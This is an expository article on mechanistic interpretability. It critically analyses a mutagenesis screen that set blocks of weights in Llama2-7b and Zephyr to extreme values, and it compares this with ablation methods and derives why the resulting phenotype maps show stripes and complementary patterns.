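# Does setting individual weights to extreme values reveal how a neural network normally works?

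## Weights, activations, ablations and what a faithful causal map would be

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training sets the model's weights, billions of stored numbers that stay the same whatever the input. Researchers can learn very little about what a weight does by looking at its value. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how such models work internally, they therefore often change part of a model and observe how the output changes.

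Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Mutagenesis screen to map the functions of parameters of Large Language Models*, saturated weights in two models, Llama2-7b and Zephyr. Saturating a weight means replacing it with an extreme value, in this case the largest or smallest number in the same matrix. They borrowed the idea from genetics, where researchers mutate genes to find out what the genes do, and they called any resulting change in the output a phenotype. To save computing time, they edited blocks of 64 by 64 weights, 4,096 at once, so their results are about blocks, and claims about single weights need separate evidence.

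Setting a weight to an extreme value creates conditions that training never produced, and the altered text may result more from those conditions than from what the weight does on ordinary text. A chart of which edits change which outputs may therefore not show what the weights normally do, even though it looks as if it does. To separate the effect of the extreme value from the weight's normal effect, one needs to know how a weight enters the computation and what removing it would mean.

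### Where a weight enters the computation

Most of the arithmetic in these models is multiplication by a matrix. A matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector y = Wx, and coordinate i of the output is a plain sum:

y_i = w_i1·x_1 + w_i2·x_2 + … + w_in·x_n

The weight w_ij appears in only one term, w_ij·x_j. The x's are activations, numbers that the model computes afresh for each input, so the weight is fixed but its contribution varies from text to text. When x_j is zero, the weight contributes nothing, however large it is. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a research note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes large weights between components that never interact on real data, and warns that such weights appear to have a role they do not have.

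Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the layer design of the Llama family, which strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. At every token position the model keeps a running vector h, the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block and then a feed-forward block, and each block F computes something from the stream and adds it back:

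new h = h + F(RMSNorm(h)), where RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

Here d is the number of coordinates and ‖h‖ is the length of the vector. The normalisation keeps the direction of h and resets its length, and a learned gain then multiplies each coordinate. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added, and it does no processing itself.

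The two blocks hold seven matrices between them. In attention, Q, K and V turn the normalised stream into a query, a key and a value at each position. The model compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and uses the shares to blend the values. The O matrix maps the blend back into the stream. The feed-forward block works on each position separately and computes

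Down · ( SiLU(Gate·x) ⊙ (Up·x) )

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones almost to zero, so that the output of Gate controls how much of the output of Up gets through.

The effect of editing a weight depends on which of the seven matrices it belongs to. Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, notes that Q, K, V, Gate and Up multiply the normalised residual stream directly, while O and Down multiply an intermediate result of their own block. Editing a weight in O or Down therefore directly changes a coordinate of the residual stream, whereas an edit in the other five affects the stream only through the attention step or the gate. By Jokar's count, Gate, Up and Down hold about two thirds of a layer's weights in Llama-2-7B.

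### Ablating an activation, and ablating one weight

Ablation replaces a part's contribution with an uninformative value to see what depends on that part. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives exact definitions of several ways to ablate activations. Zero ablation replaces the activation with 0. Mean ablation uses the activation's average over a chosen set of inputs. Resample ablation uses its value on another input drawn at random. Optimal ablation uses the constant that minimises the expected loss, where the loss measures how far the ablated model's predictions stray from those of the intact model. Li and Janson call all of these total ablation, because the replacement is statistically independent of the current input.

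Zero ablation can set an activation to an unusual value, for example when that activation normally stays near 5. Mean and resample ablation have an advantage here, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), because they delete the information that varies across inputs and keep what is constant. Zero and mean ablation hardly differ when average activations are close to zero, as *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports for Llama and Mistral models.

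A fitted constant is preferable because it minimizes the damage a replacement does beyond deleting information. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It can delete information that later layers would have used, which is what the researcher wants to measure. It can also "spoof" those layers by inserting information that makes the model treat the input as a different one, or that conflicts with the rest of the model's computation and produces activations unlike any seen in training. All total ablations delete information equally thoroughly, so if one does more damage than the least damaging one, the excess must come from spoofing. The optimal constant is always the least damaging, because the expected damage from a random replacement that ignores the input is an average of the damage from individual constants, which can't be lower than the damage from the best constant.

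A weight is the same for every input, so averaging it over many texts or resampling it from another text leaves it unchanged. Mean and resample ablation therefore have to act on the weight's contribution, w_ij·x_j, which varies with the input. Li and Janson do something similar when they ablate a single connection between two components and leave the sending component's other connections alone. Replacing x_j itself would be a much larger edit, because it would affect every output that uses x_j.

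The single-weight forms in the table follow from Li and Janson's definitions. The numbers are invented for illustration. The weight is 0.02; the activation is 0.8 on the current input, 0.5 on average and 0.3 on another input; and the extreme value c is 1.5.

| Treatment | w_ij·x_j becomes | Equivalent edit to the layer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | w_ij·x_j | none | 0.016 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | set the weight to 0 | 0 |
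| Mean ablation | w_ij·E[x_j] | set the weight to 0, add w_ij·E[x_j] to output i | 0.010 |
| Resample ablation | w_ij·x_j′, from another input | set the weight to 0, add a value that changes from draw to draw | 0.006 |
| Optimal ablation | a* | set the weight to 0, add a constant fitted to minimise loss | depends on the task |
| Saturation | c·x_j | set the weight to c | 1.2 |

Saturation differs from the other interventions because it removes no information at the point of the edit. The new contribution c·x_j still varies with the input and carries the same information as w_ij·x_j, but in this example it is 75 times larger. Later layers may well lose information because the enlarged term drowns it out, but that loss results from what the edit added, so in Li and Janson's terms the intervention begins as spoofing.

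Setting weights to their mean is a different operation from the mean ablation in the table. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix at a time, and as a control set weights to the average of the stored weights instead. This is a sensible control for the choice of zero. Each altered weight then contributes the average weight times x_j, which still varies with the input.

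### On and off the manifold

The activations that a model produces on normal text fill only a small part of the space of possible values. Researchers call this part the manifold and picture it as a surface or region. An internal state is on-manifold if it resembles states the model reaches on normal inputs, and off-manifold if it does not. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers who run causal experiments on networks generally assume that the states they create are realistic, often without testing the assumption.

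A state can leave the natural manifold even when each of its numbers stays within its usual range. Grant and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which the natural states fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of the state at the far right edge with the second coordinate of the state at the very top gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. A resample ablation can therefore move a state off the manifold too. Saturation can do so more crudely, by driving a single coordinate to a value it never naturally takes.

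An experiment can still be valid if it pushes activations off the manifold. Suppose a disturbance v is added to the activations h, and the next weight matrix W gives Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, so the matrix's output is unchanged. Grant and colleagues argue that whether such a disturbance is harmless depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A claim about the whole matrix still holds, but a claim about one weight's share of the sum may not, because the separate terms w_ij·(h_j + v_j) have changed even though their sum has not. This matters for maps of single weights, which describe those terms.

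### Four claims a phenotype might support

A faithful causal map would assign functions to weights that match what those weights do on normal inputs. Causal abstraction makes this testable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) considers a high-level description of a network correct if interventions on the description have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. Suppose a map assigns a weight the function of helping to pass the subject's number (singular or plural) to the verb. Removing the weight's contribution should then weaken agreement in ordinary sentences, and substituting its contribution from a sentence with a plural subject should make a plural verb more likely. Both interventions should have little effect on text with no verb to agree. Most single weights may have no function that anyone could describe this way, in which case a faithful map of individual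 weights would be mostly blank.

If setting a weight to an extreme value changes the output, someone might conclude that the output is sensitive to the weight, that the weight is necessary for some task, that it normally carries out a particular function, or that this function is located in it.

Sensitivity is easy to show, because it requires only that the output differ for some input and some replacement value, and any phenotype is an example of this. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) accept that an intervention can support the claim that intervening here changes behaviour under the tested conditions, but not the further claim that "this is the mechanism".

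A task needs a part of the network if removing that part makes the behaviour disappear. Saturating a weight removes nothing, so it can't test for need. A better test, using the definitions above, is to replace w_ij·x_j with a fitted constant. If this can be done without hurting performance on a task, the task does not need what the weight passes on about the input, even if saturating the weight has a dramatic effect. Removal experiments also need a control, because damage of any sort tends to hurt performance. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed the set of attention heads and feed-forward blocks that seemed to matter for a task, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop after removing a random set of the same size and make-up. For most tasks, removing the chosen set did more damage. But removing the set for a different task hurt nearly as much, with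 an average difference of 0.7 percentage points for one method of finding the sets and 5.4 for another. A weight could likewise be necessary for one task because it is necessary for all of them, though these experiments removed whole components, which are far larger than a weight or a block of weights.

Whether a network depends on a weight also doesn't show what the weight normally does. Other weights might take over its job when it is removed, so removal would show little. Conversely, inferring a weight's function from the effect of saturating it requires assuming that the changed output arrived by the route the weight normally uses. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list a corresponding assumption for experiments that swap activations, that the swap does not activate dormant parallel circuits, and complain that papers rarely state it. None of the ten papers they audited had a section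 on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Roll and colleagues are more careful. Because zeroing weights can create states unlike those of training, they treat their results as a controlled stress test of the model rather than as evidence of the damaged part's normal function.

The claim about location is the most demanding, because it adds that the function sits in this weight and not elsewhere. It faces a mathematical obstacle, since different sets of stored weights can compute the same function. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. Each new weight would then be a mixture of many old ones. More simply, one can also double the normalisation gain on coordinate j and halve column j in every matrix that uses that normalised vector, which leaves all the products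 and the output on every input unchanged. But if a matrix's largest weight was in column j, the largest value in that matrix has probably changed, and so has the value that a saturation screen would write into all the other weights. Two models that give the same output on every possible text could therefore yield different phenotype maps.

Individual coordinates can still be meaningful in the models people train. *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* starts from the observation that single coordinates of the stream have special significance in practice, contrary to the theory, and provisionally attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each dimension. Coordinates inside the feed-forward block are meaningful regardless, because the SiLU gate acts on them one at a time and an arbitrary rotation there would change the function.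 A location claim might therefore be true of a particular trained model as stored, but it would need evidence from that model's behaviour on normal inputs, which the position of a phenotype in a matrix does not provide.

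## The screens of Llama2-7b and Zephyr with maximum and minimum weights

Hu and colleagues posted their screen in August 2024 and last revised it in January 2026. It covered every attention and feed-forward matrix in Meta's Llama2-7b and in Zephyr, a chat model that Hugging Face built on Mistral 7B. Each model has 32 layers with seven of these matrices per layer, or 224 in all.

### How the screen worked

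They divided each matrix into squares of 64 by 64 weights and edited one square at a time. Besides the maximum and minimum edits, they tried setting a whole square to zero. They then ran the edited model on a prompt and compared its output with the intact model's.

The residual stream of Llama2-7b has 4,096 coordinates, so Q, K, V and O each contain 64 × 64 = 4,096 squares. The feed-forward block has 11,008 intermediate numbers, so Gate, Up and Down each contain 64 × 172 = 11,008 squares. Each layer therefore has 4 × 4,096 + 3 × 11,008 = 49,408 squares, and the model has 1,581,056. Zephyr has about 1.70 million because its matrices have slightly different shapes. With one maximum and one minimum edit per square, a single prompt requires about 3.16 million edited versions of Llama2-7b. Editing its weights one by one would require 4,096 times as many.

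Hu and colleagues ran seven experiments, some on both models and some on only one.

| Experiment | Task | Length limit in tokens | Temperature | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python0 | Write a bubble sort program in Python | 150 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Python10 | The same | 150 | 0.7 | 10 |
| Java | Write a bubble sort program in Java | 150 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Drosophila | Describe the life cycle of the fruit fly | 150 | 0.7 | 0 |
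| Newton | Describe Isaac Newton's achievements and influence | 300 | 0.7 | 0 |
| P53 | List ten pathways by which the protein p53 is involved in cancer | 300 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Mmlu21 | Answer 21 multiple-choice questions on international law | not stated | not stated | 0 |

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token. At 0.7 it draws a token at random, but favours probable tokens somewhat more than the model's unadjusted probabilities would. The seed fixes the random numbers, so the same model with the same prompt should produce the same text each time.

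An edit counted as having a phenotype if it changed even one word in a text or one letter among the 21 answers. An edit that changed nothing was called "silent".

The authors selected the 21 law questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge across many subjects, so that the intact model got 14 right and 7 wrong. Guessing among the four answer letters would average about 5 right. They called an edit "underperforming" if the score fell below 10, and "destructive" if the model answered any of the questions with something other than A, B, C or D.

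For the descriptive texts they counted how often each word occurred, wrote the counts as a vector, and took the cosine similarity between the vectors u and v of the two texts:

similarity = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Identical counts give 1, and texts with no words in common give 0. The measure ignores word order, so "the egg becomes a larva" and "a larva becomes the egg" score 1. A correct description in different words can score low. Hu and colleagues concede that the measure uses very little of the information in the output and ask for better methods.

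### Which edits changed the output

Setting weights to extreme values produced phenotypes more often than setting them to zero, in most cases by several orders of magnitude. The authors put the exact counts in a supplementary table and did not analyze the zero-value edits further.

The discarded zero edits may be more informative about what the weights normally do. Zeroing a square removes its contribution, so if the model still writes the same text word for word, it did not need that square for that prompt, at least while all the others were in place. Extreme edits can't have changed the output more than 100% of the time, so a gap of "several orders of magnitude" puts the rate for zeros below 1%, and a map of the zero edits would have been almost blank.

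The extreme edits, by contrast, produced many different texts about the life cycle of the fruit fly Drosophila. For a later analysis, Hu and colleagues kept at most three edits for each distinct text, which left 127,350 edits from Llama2-7b and 136,522 from Zephyr, so each model must have written more than 42,000 different texts. They say that most phenotypes were very weak, and give one altered answer out of 21 as an example.

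Coding prompts generally led to fewer phenotypes than descriptive ones. On the law questions, Llama2-7b had about as many phenotypes as on the descriptive prompts, but Zephyr had far fewer. More than a third of Zephyr's matrices had no phenotype on the law questions, and most of these were after layer 16. In all the other experiments on either model, every matrix had at least one. Except for Zephyr on the law questions, layers with many phenotypes in one experiment tended to have many in another.

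The phenotypes clustered in rows and columns. The most striking columns were in the V matrices, where the same positions were sensitive to both maximum and minimum edits in layer after layer and on many prompts. These were columns 22 and 39 in Llama2-7b and column 32 in Zephyr, counted in squares. Each includes a coordinate where the model has a massive activation, a very large and nearly constant value on a few tokens.

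The paper's pictures of the Gate and Up matrices are transposed, so a row in one of those pictures is a column of the stored matrix. This could affect a result presented as an exception, that every phenotype on the law questions lay along two rows instead of columns in the Gate matrix of Zephyr's layer 28. If those rows were read off the transposed picture, they are columns of the stored matrix, and the result is not an exception. One caption also refers to conserved rows in V where the text refers to columns.

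All the phenotypes in those two rows were destructive. About a third of the edits left the model with no usable answers. The rest produced a mixture of usable and unusable answers, and whenever the model answered with a letter, it was the one the intact model would have chosen, right or wrong. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model kept its knowledge but had trouble expressing it. The matching letters support this, and they also show that the test score would be a misleading measure of legal knowledge.

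By the authors' criteria, 14% of the matrices in Llama2-7b responded mainly to maximum edits and 19% mainly to minimum edits. In Zephyr the figures were 14% and 11%. The authors regard this difference in sensitivity as an intrinsic property of the models because it depended little on the prompt. Even neighbouring layers could differ. In Llama2-7b, the Down matrix of layer 25 was more sensitive to minimum edits, while those of layers 24 and 26 were more sensitive to maximum edits.

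Within a matrix, many columns came in complementary pairs. Where a square in one column responded to the maximum, the square beside it in the other column tended to respond to the minimum. To make the pattern visible, the authors picked the column that correlated best with all the others and sorted the rest by their correlation with it. After sorting, most matrices looked fairly symmetrical, but Gate did not. The authors suggest this is because the SiLU function acts on Gate's output. Sorting by correlation produces some order even in random data, and the paper doesn't compare its maps with shuffled ones, so it is hard to tell how strong the fainter patterns are.

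Very few edits did serious damage on both measures. Hu and colleagues found 421 in Llama2-7b and 922 in Zephyr that lowered the similarity of the Drosophila text below 0.5 and the law score to 8 or less. That is roughly one extreme edit in 7,500 for Llama2-7b and one in 3,700 for Zephyr. These edits fell in only 21 matrices of Llama2-7b and 14 of Zephyr, and over 90% of them lay on columns in at most four matrices of each model. Most also disrupted the other descriptive texts.

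Other edits harmed only one of the tasks. In the Down matrix of Zephyr's layer 30, edits in several columns badly disrupted all three descriptive texts, but no edit in that matrix changed any law answer. Some edits elsewhere lowered the law score and left the Drosophila text unchanged. The authors attribute this to the different sensitivities of the two tests, a more cautious explanation than specialisation for prose or for questions. After a multiple-choice prompt with five worked examples, the model's output is largely limited to one of four letters, so an edit that makes unusual words more likely could ruin an essay without changing how the four letters rank.

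The researchers call the screen a powerful tool for understanding language models. They think the conserved columns have some structural or functional significance, and they see the severely sensitive places as targets for further work on mechanisms. They make a stronger claim when they compare the models. In Llama2-7b, the feed-forward matrices of the last two layers produced an unusually large number of distinct phenotypes, while in Zephyr the numbers were more even. The researchers infer that Llama2-7b leaves more of its parameters underused and relies too heavily on its last two layers, and that this probably explains why it performs worse. The comparison can't establish that, because the two models also differ in their training and in the shapes of their matrices.

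### Poems and dialogues from Zephyr

A few edits made Zephyr answer the fruit-fly prompt with creative writing. One edited model wrote a poem that began with someone staring through a microscope at wriggling embryos, then treated the egg, embryo, larva and pupa as a series of lessons. Another wrote a dialogue in which a character named otta considers becoming a fly, and another character, dave, asks whether otta means a fruit fly or a house fly.

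Hu and colleagues called these "writer" mutations and checked whether their effects were specific to one prompt. They added 150 prompts generated by ChatGPT, for a total of 101 literary expressions and 50 factual statements. They ran all 151 prompts on each of the 263,872 edits kept from the Drosophila experiment, producing almost 40 million texts, and recorded the most frequent opening word for each edit. This word was "The" for more than 98% of the Zephyr edits and a rarer word for 2,192. With one of the writer edits, 101 of the 151 texts opened with "staring", whereas the intact model's most frequent opening was "The", in 76 texts.

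The edits with rare opening words were in 21 of the 224 matrices, especially the Down matrices of layers 1 and 30. Edits with the same opening word tended to be in the same row, even in different layers. Each row of squares in a Down matrix corresponds to 64 coordinates of the residual stream, so edits in the same row of different Down matrices affected the same coordinates.

The best poems came from edits that left all 21 law answers unchanged. Edits with low law scores produced incoherent text. The edits that made the model a better writer also did about as well as the intact model on the coding prompts and the full MMLU test, according to the authors, who do not show the data. The writing was noticeably worse on the factual statements. In Llama2-7b, 1,636 edits also produced rare opening words, but they did not change the form of its answers.

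Hu and colleagues think the writer edits reveal a capacity for inventive writing that people could develop and use. The poems are coherent, and random damage seems unlikely to produce them. But the edit may have supplied only the opening word. A language model continues the text it is given, and an answer about fruit flies that begins with "staring" is more likely to become a poem than an encyclopedia entry. The name "otta" may have a similar explanation. It looks like a fragment of a word, but once it appeared at the start of a line with a colon after it, it served as a speaker's name, and the natural continuation was a reply from a second speaker. An easy test, which Hu and colleagues do not report, would be to give the intact Zephyr the prompt followed by "staring" and let it continue. If it also wrote poems, the edited weights would have no particular connection with poetry.

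All these texts used seed 0, so the random numbers may also have affected which words appeared. PyTorch, the software library usually used for such experiments, draws a token by assigning a random number to every candidate and picking the one whose probability is largest relative to its number. If the program reset the seed before each prompt, every token got the same number at the start of all 151 texts, so the same tokens were favored there each time. The paper does not specify whether the program did this. Repeating the experiment with a few other seeds would show whether "staring" depends on the edit alone or on the edit together with seed 0.

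### One changed token can change the whole text

The same issue affects every experiment that used temperature 0.7. Each sampled token becomes part of the input for all later tokens, so sampling one different token can change the rest of the text.

Suppose the intact model gives one word a probability of 60% and another 40%, and an edit shifts these to 59.7% and 40.3%. The choice of word will then change in 0.3% of possible draws. A Drosophila text has around 140 new tokens, and if the edit shifted the probabilities this much at every token, the chance of at least one change would be 1 − 0.997^140, or about 34%. For a Newton text of around 290 tokens, it would be 58%. An edit with the same slight effect throughout would count as a phenotype much more often in the Newton experiment because the text is longer. The number of phenotypes is therefore a poor way to compare prompts with different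 length limits.

A model can produce different texts from the same prompt even when nobody edits its weights and the program makes no random draws. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, describes asking a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". They differed because the server processed varying numbers of requests together, which changed the order in which it added numbers, and that order slightly affects how computers round sums. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were the same.

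Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, traced such divergences to near-ties between tokens. They ran four models on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size (the number of requests processed together), again always taking the most probable token. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run they had 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model wrote "have" instead. More than 90% of one reasoning model's answers to a set of maths problems diverged somewhere when the computer used a common 16-bit number format, compared with 2.2% with 32 bits. Those answers could be many thousands of tokens long, so the percentages would be lower for texts of 140 tokens. Yuan and colleagues found that rounding also added variation to average scores when tokens were sampled randomly at temperature 0.7.

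But rounding alone can't explain the phenotypes in the mutagenesis screen. If tiny numerical differences had been enough to change the texts, the zero edits would have changed them too, provided they ran on the same equipment. By the arithmetic above, a rate below 1% for 140 tokens means that zeroing a square typically shifted the choice of a token by less than 0.01 percentage points. Extreme values must have disturbed the model much more. Still, such a small shift is surprising given what rounding can do in 16-bit arithmetic, so anyone who repeats the screen should check the zero edits early.

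So the extreme edits had real effects on the computation, but a changed text reveals little about their size or kind. Some of the results suggest that many phenotypes arose where two possible next tokens were almost equally likely and the edit changed which one the model chose. Hu and colleagues note that edits in different parts of a matrix could give identical outputs. When two unrelated edits lead to the same text, the most likely explanation is that both changed the same choice and the model then continued much as it would have without any edit. The lower counts for code fit this explanation, because a standard sorting program leaves fewer choices open than an essay does.

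The two Python experiments are the best check available because they differ only in the seed, and a weight's normal function can't depend on which random numbers a program uses to pick words. These two maps overlapped more than any other pair for Llama2-7b, which is evidence that the maps reflect something stable about the model and the prompt. But the overlap score also counts a square that is silent in both maps as a full match. If 80% of the squares were silent in each of two unrelated maps, 64% would match just because they were silent in both. The complementary patterns were also noticeably stronger with seed 10 than with seed 0, especially in the feed-forward matrices. The paper acknowledges that these patterns are more sensitive to variation than the others. Near-ties may be the reason, because only a push in one direction can change the outcome of a near-tie, and different seeds lead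 the model through different near-ties.

The screens don't include a comparison between texts that the intact model generated with different seeds. Such texts will also differ in their words, so their similarity would show how low the score can fall when no weight has changed. Without that baseline, it is hard to interpret a Drosophila similarity of 0.7 or even 0.5.

These problems affect the law questions less, since each answer is a single letter and the authors did not use temperature 0.7. Llama2-7b had about as many phenotypes on these questions as on the descriptive prompts, so random sampling can't explain all of them. Near-ties could still explain many, because if two letters are almost equally probable on even one question, thousands of slight disturbances could change the answer and count as phenotypes. But one such question can't explain the 421 and 922 severe edits, since a model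 has to lose at least six correct answers to fall from 14 to 8. These edits are the screen's firmest result, and they are evidence that some places in the network are extraordinarily sensitive to extreme values.

Measuring probabilities before the model has written anything avoids the sampling problem. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) describes experiments that multiplied weights by random noise and recorded the next-token probabilities at the first pass through the disturbed network, because the model's own tokens would otherwise re-enter as input and corrupt the measurement. In a screen like that of Hu and colleagues, this method would measure how far each square moved the probabilities, without depending on a seed. Feeding the edited model the intact model's text would extend the method to later positions, since both models would always continue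 from the same words.

### Intermediate values and single weights

Hu and colleagues report no edits between zero and the extremes, such as doubling a square's weights or moving them a tenth of the way to the maximum. One square might have an effect that grows steadily from small changes upward, while another might do nothing until its weights are far outside their usual range. The first would be easier to connect with its normal function, but the map would show both as the same coloured dot.

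Weights can also be disturbed by graded amounts. *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles* (2026) disturbed a model that names pictures by replacing each selected weight w with w × (1 + ε), where ε is a random number with standard deviation σ. It tested 4,840 settings, combining 40 layers, 11 fractions of units affected and 11 values of σ from 1.0 to 2.0. Even the weakest noise in this range is large, typically changing a weight by about its own size. But the design shows how errors change with the amount of disturbance, and it scales the change to each weight instead of setting thousands of weights to the same number.

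The mutagenesis screen used each matrix's own maximum and minimum, so the size of the edits also varies between matrices, and the paper does not report by how much. A matrix whose largest weight is 2 gets much larger edits than one whose largest weight is 0.5, and it may look more sensitive for that reason alone. This could also explain why some matrices were more sensitive to one extreme than the other. If a matrix has a maximum of 1.5 and a minimum of −0.4, I would expect the maximum edits to have more effect. Publishing the 448 extreme values for each model next to the maps would let readers check this.

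The results also don't show which weights within a square make it sensitive. When a square is severely sensitive, the cause could be all 4,096 weights together, the 64 that multiply one unusual activation, or a single weight. Testing every weight in the model would have been infeasible, but testing every weight inside the severe squares of Llama2-7b would have been manageable. Even if the 421 edits all lay in different squares, these would contain about 1.7 million weights, hardly more than the number of squares already tested for each prompt. The paper reports no such follow-up, and although its code is public, nobody seems to have published a replication using either squares or single weights.

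## What an extreme value does to a matrix's output

Hu and colleagues describe where phenotypes fall in each matrix, but they do not derive how an extreme value changes the matrix's output. The derivation below is this reference's own and uses only the layer equations already given. It predicts the stripes and complementary patterns in the screens without assuming that any weight has its own function.

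### One weight and a block of weights

Output i of a matrix is the sum of the terms w_ij·x_j. Replacing w_ij with an extreme value c alters one term, so

change in y_i = (c − w_ij)·x_j

and the matrix's other outputs stay the same. Suppose the weight is 0.05, the input x_j averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and c is 1.5. Saturation then shifts the output by 1.45 × 2 = 2.9. Zeroing the weight shifts it by only −0.1, and mean ablation by about 0.005 in either direction.

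Some real inputs are this steady. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) measured the inputs to the matrices that write attention results into the residual stream of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. The steadiest input in layer 2 averaged −2.688 with a standard deviation of 0.067. The last column of the table uses that input with the same invented weight and extreme value.

| Treatment | Shift in output i | Invented input | Measured Qwen input |
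|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | −w_ij·x_j | −0.1 | +0.13 |
| Mean ablation | w_ij·(E[x_j] − x_j) | about ±0.005 | about ±0.003 |
| Resample ablation | w_ij·(x_j′ − x_j) | about ±0.007 | about ±0.005 |
| Saturation | (c − w_ij)·x_j | +2.9 | −3.9 |

With the invented input, saturation moves the output 580 times as far as mean ablation does. The shift is nearly the same on every text, varying by only 1.45 × 0.1 = 0.145, so the edit acts almost like a constant added to the output. A map of the weight's function would have to describe the ±0.005 variation through which the weight normally passes on information about the input.

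Most inputs are less steady. For the median channel in the same layer, Syed found that the average was only 0.15 times the standard deviation, so the shift caused by saturation changes sign from token to token.

Now set a whole block to c, with output rows I and input columns J. For every output i in I,

change in y_i = c·S_J − Σ_J w_ij·x_j, where S_J = Σ_J x_j

The first part adds the same amount to all 64 outputs. It corresponds to adding c·1_I·1_Jᵀ to the matrix, where 1_I is a vector with ones at the coordinates in I and zeros elsewhere, and 1_J is the same for J. This added matrix has rank one, meaning that it can only add multiples of a single vector, here 1_I. The second part is the block's original contribution, which zeroing the block would also remove.

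An extreme edit is thus a zero edit plus a push. Since the zero edits in the screens almost never changed the text, the push must cause nearly all the phenotypes. The push does not depend on the weights that were in the block. If two matrices have the same maximum and receive the same inputs, a maximum edit at the same place gives both the same push, even if their original weights there were entirely different.

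Saturating a block also changes the output far more than saturating one weight. If 64 inputs vary independently around zero with a typical size of 1, their sum is typically about 8. With c = 1.5, each of the 64 outputs moves by about 12, so the added vector has a length of about 12 × √64 = 96, compared with 1.5 for a single saturated weight. The ratio is smaller if one huge input dominates the sum, but the block's vector is still eight times as long because it changes 64 outputs instead of one. A phenotype from a block is therefore weak evidence that any single weight inside it would produce one.

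### Why the maps have stripes and complementary patterns

Consider a point in the text where the model is choosing between two tokens. It computes a score for each before turning the scores into probabilities, and the difference m between the scores decides which is more likely. Let G_I(t) be the amount by which m rises when the 64 outputs in I all rise by one small unit at position t. To first order, meaning for changes small enough that effects simply add up, the push gives

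change in m ≈ c · Σ_t S_J(t)·G_I(t)

The sum runs over the positions in the text, and each term multiplies how much input arrives at the block by how sensitive the choice is to the block's output. For a single weight, the corresponding sum of x_j(t) times the sensitivity to output i is the gradient of m with respect to w_ij, which training software routinely computes. One backward pass, which takes about as much compute as a training step on one text, would therefore give the first-order estimate for every square in the model. Comparing that estimate with the map from 3.16 million edited models would show how much the screen adds to it.

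When one position dominates the sum, or the inputs hardly vary between positions, the estimate reduces to a column factor times a row factor. The whole map of a Down matrix in Llama2-7b, which has 11,008 squares, would then depend on only 64 row factors and 172 column factors.

In this small invented example of such a map, the extremes are 1.5 and −1.5, and the chosen token changes when m rises by at least 1. The entries show which edit changes the token.

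| Output sensitivity | Input sum 60 | Input sum 2 | Input sum −2 | Input sum 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | maximum | maximum | minimum | silent |
| −0.5 | minimum | minimum | maximum | silent |
| 0.02 | maximum | silent | silent | silent |

The first column is a stripe because its input is so large that even the least sensitive row responds. A very sensitive output would likewise make a stripe along its row. The second and third columns are complementary because their inputs have opposite signs. The first two rows are also complementary. Hu and colleagues note that a complementary pattern along one axis mathematically implies one along the other. The numbers in the table are arbitrary, and none represents a function such as grammar or arithmetic.

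Some columns in the V matrices responded to both extremes. A text of 140 tokens contains many choices, some of which change when m rises and others when it falls. If the input to a column is large enough, either extreme will change at least one choice. Longer texts should also blur the complementary patterns, because each choice has its own row and column factors and the map superimposes them all.

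The map would still show which inputs are large and which outputs the next token is sensitive to in the intact model, because it reflects the inputs and first-order sensitivities of normal operation. But these are properties of whole rows and columns, so the map would look much the same whether the weight where a row and column cross was important or useless.

### Where the first-order estimate fails

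Extreme edits are often too large for their effects to be additive. One reason is the normalisation at the start of each block. If the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates of typical size 1, its length is 64. Adding a vector of length 96 at right angles to it increases the length to about 115, and normalisation then shrinks the original contents to 55% of their former size. Later layers therefore receive a weaker version of all the information that was already in the stream, including information unrelated to the edited block. Saturating a single weight, if that adds a vector of length 1.5, would shrink the original contents by about 0.03%.

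Edits to Q and K act through the softmax, which turns attention scores into shares. If two positions have equal scores, each gets 50% of the attention. Raising one score by 1 gives that position 73%, close to the first-order estimate of 75%. Raising it by 3 gives that position 95%, but the first-order estimate is 125%, which is impossible.

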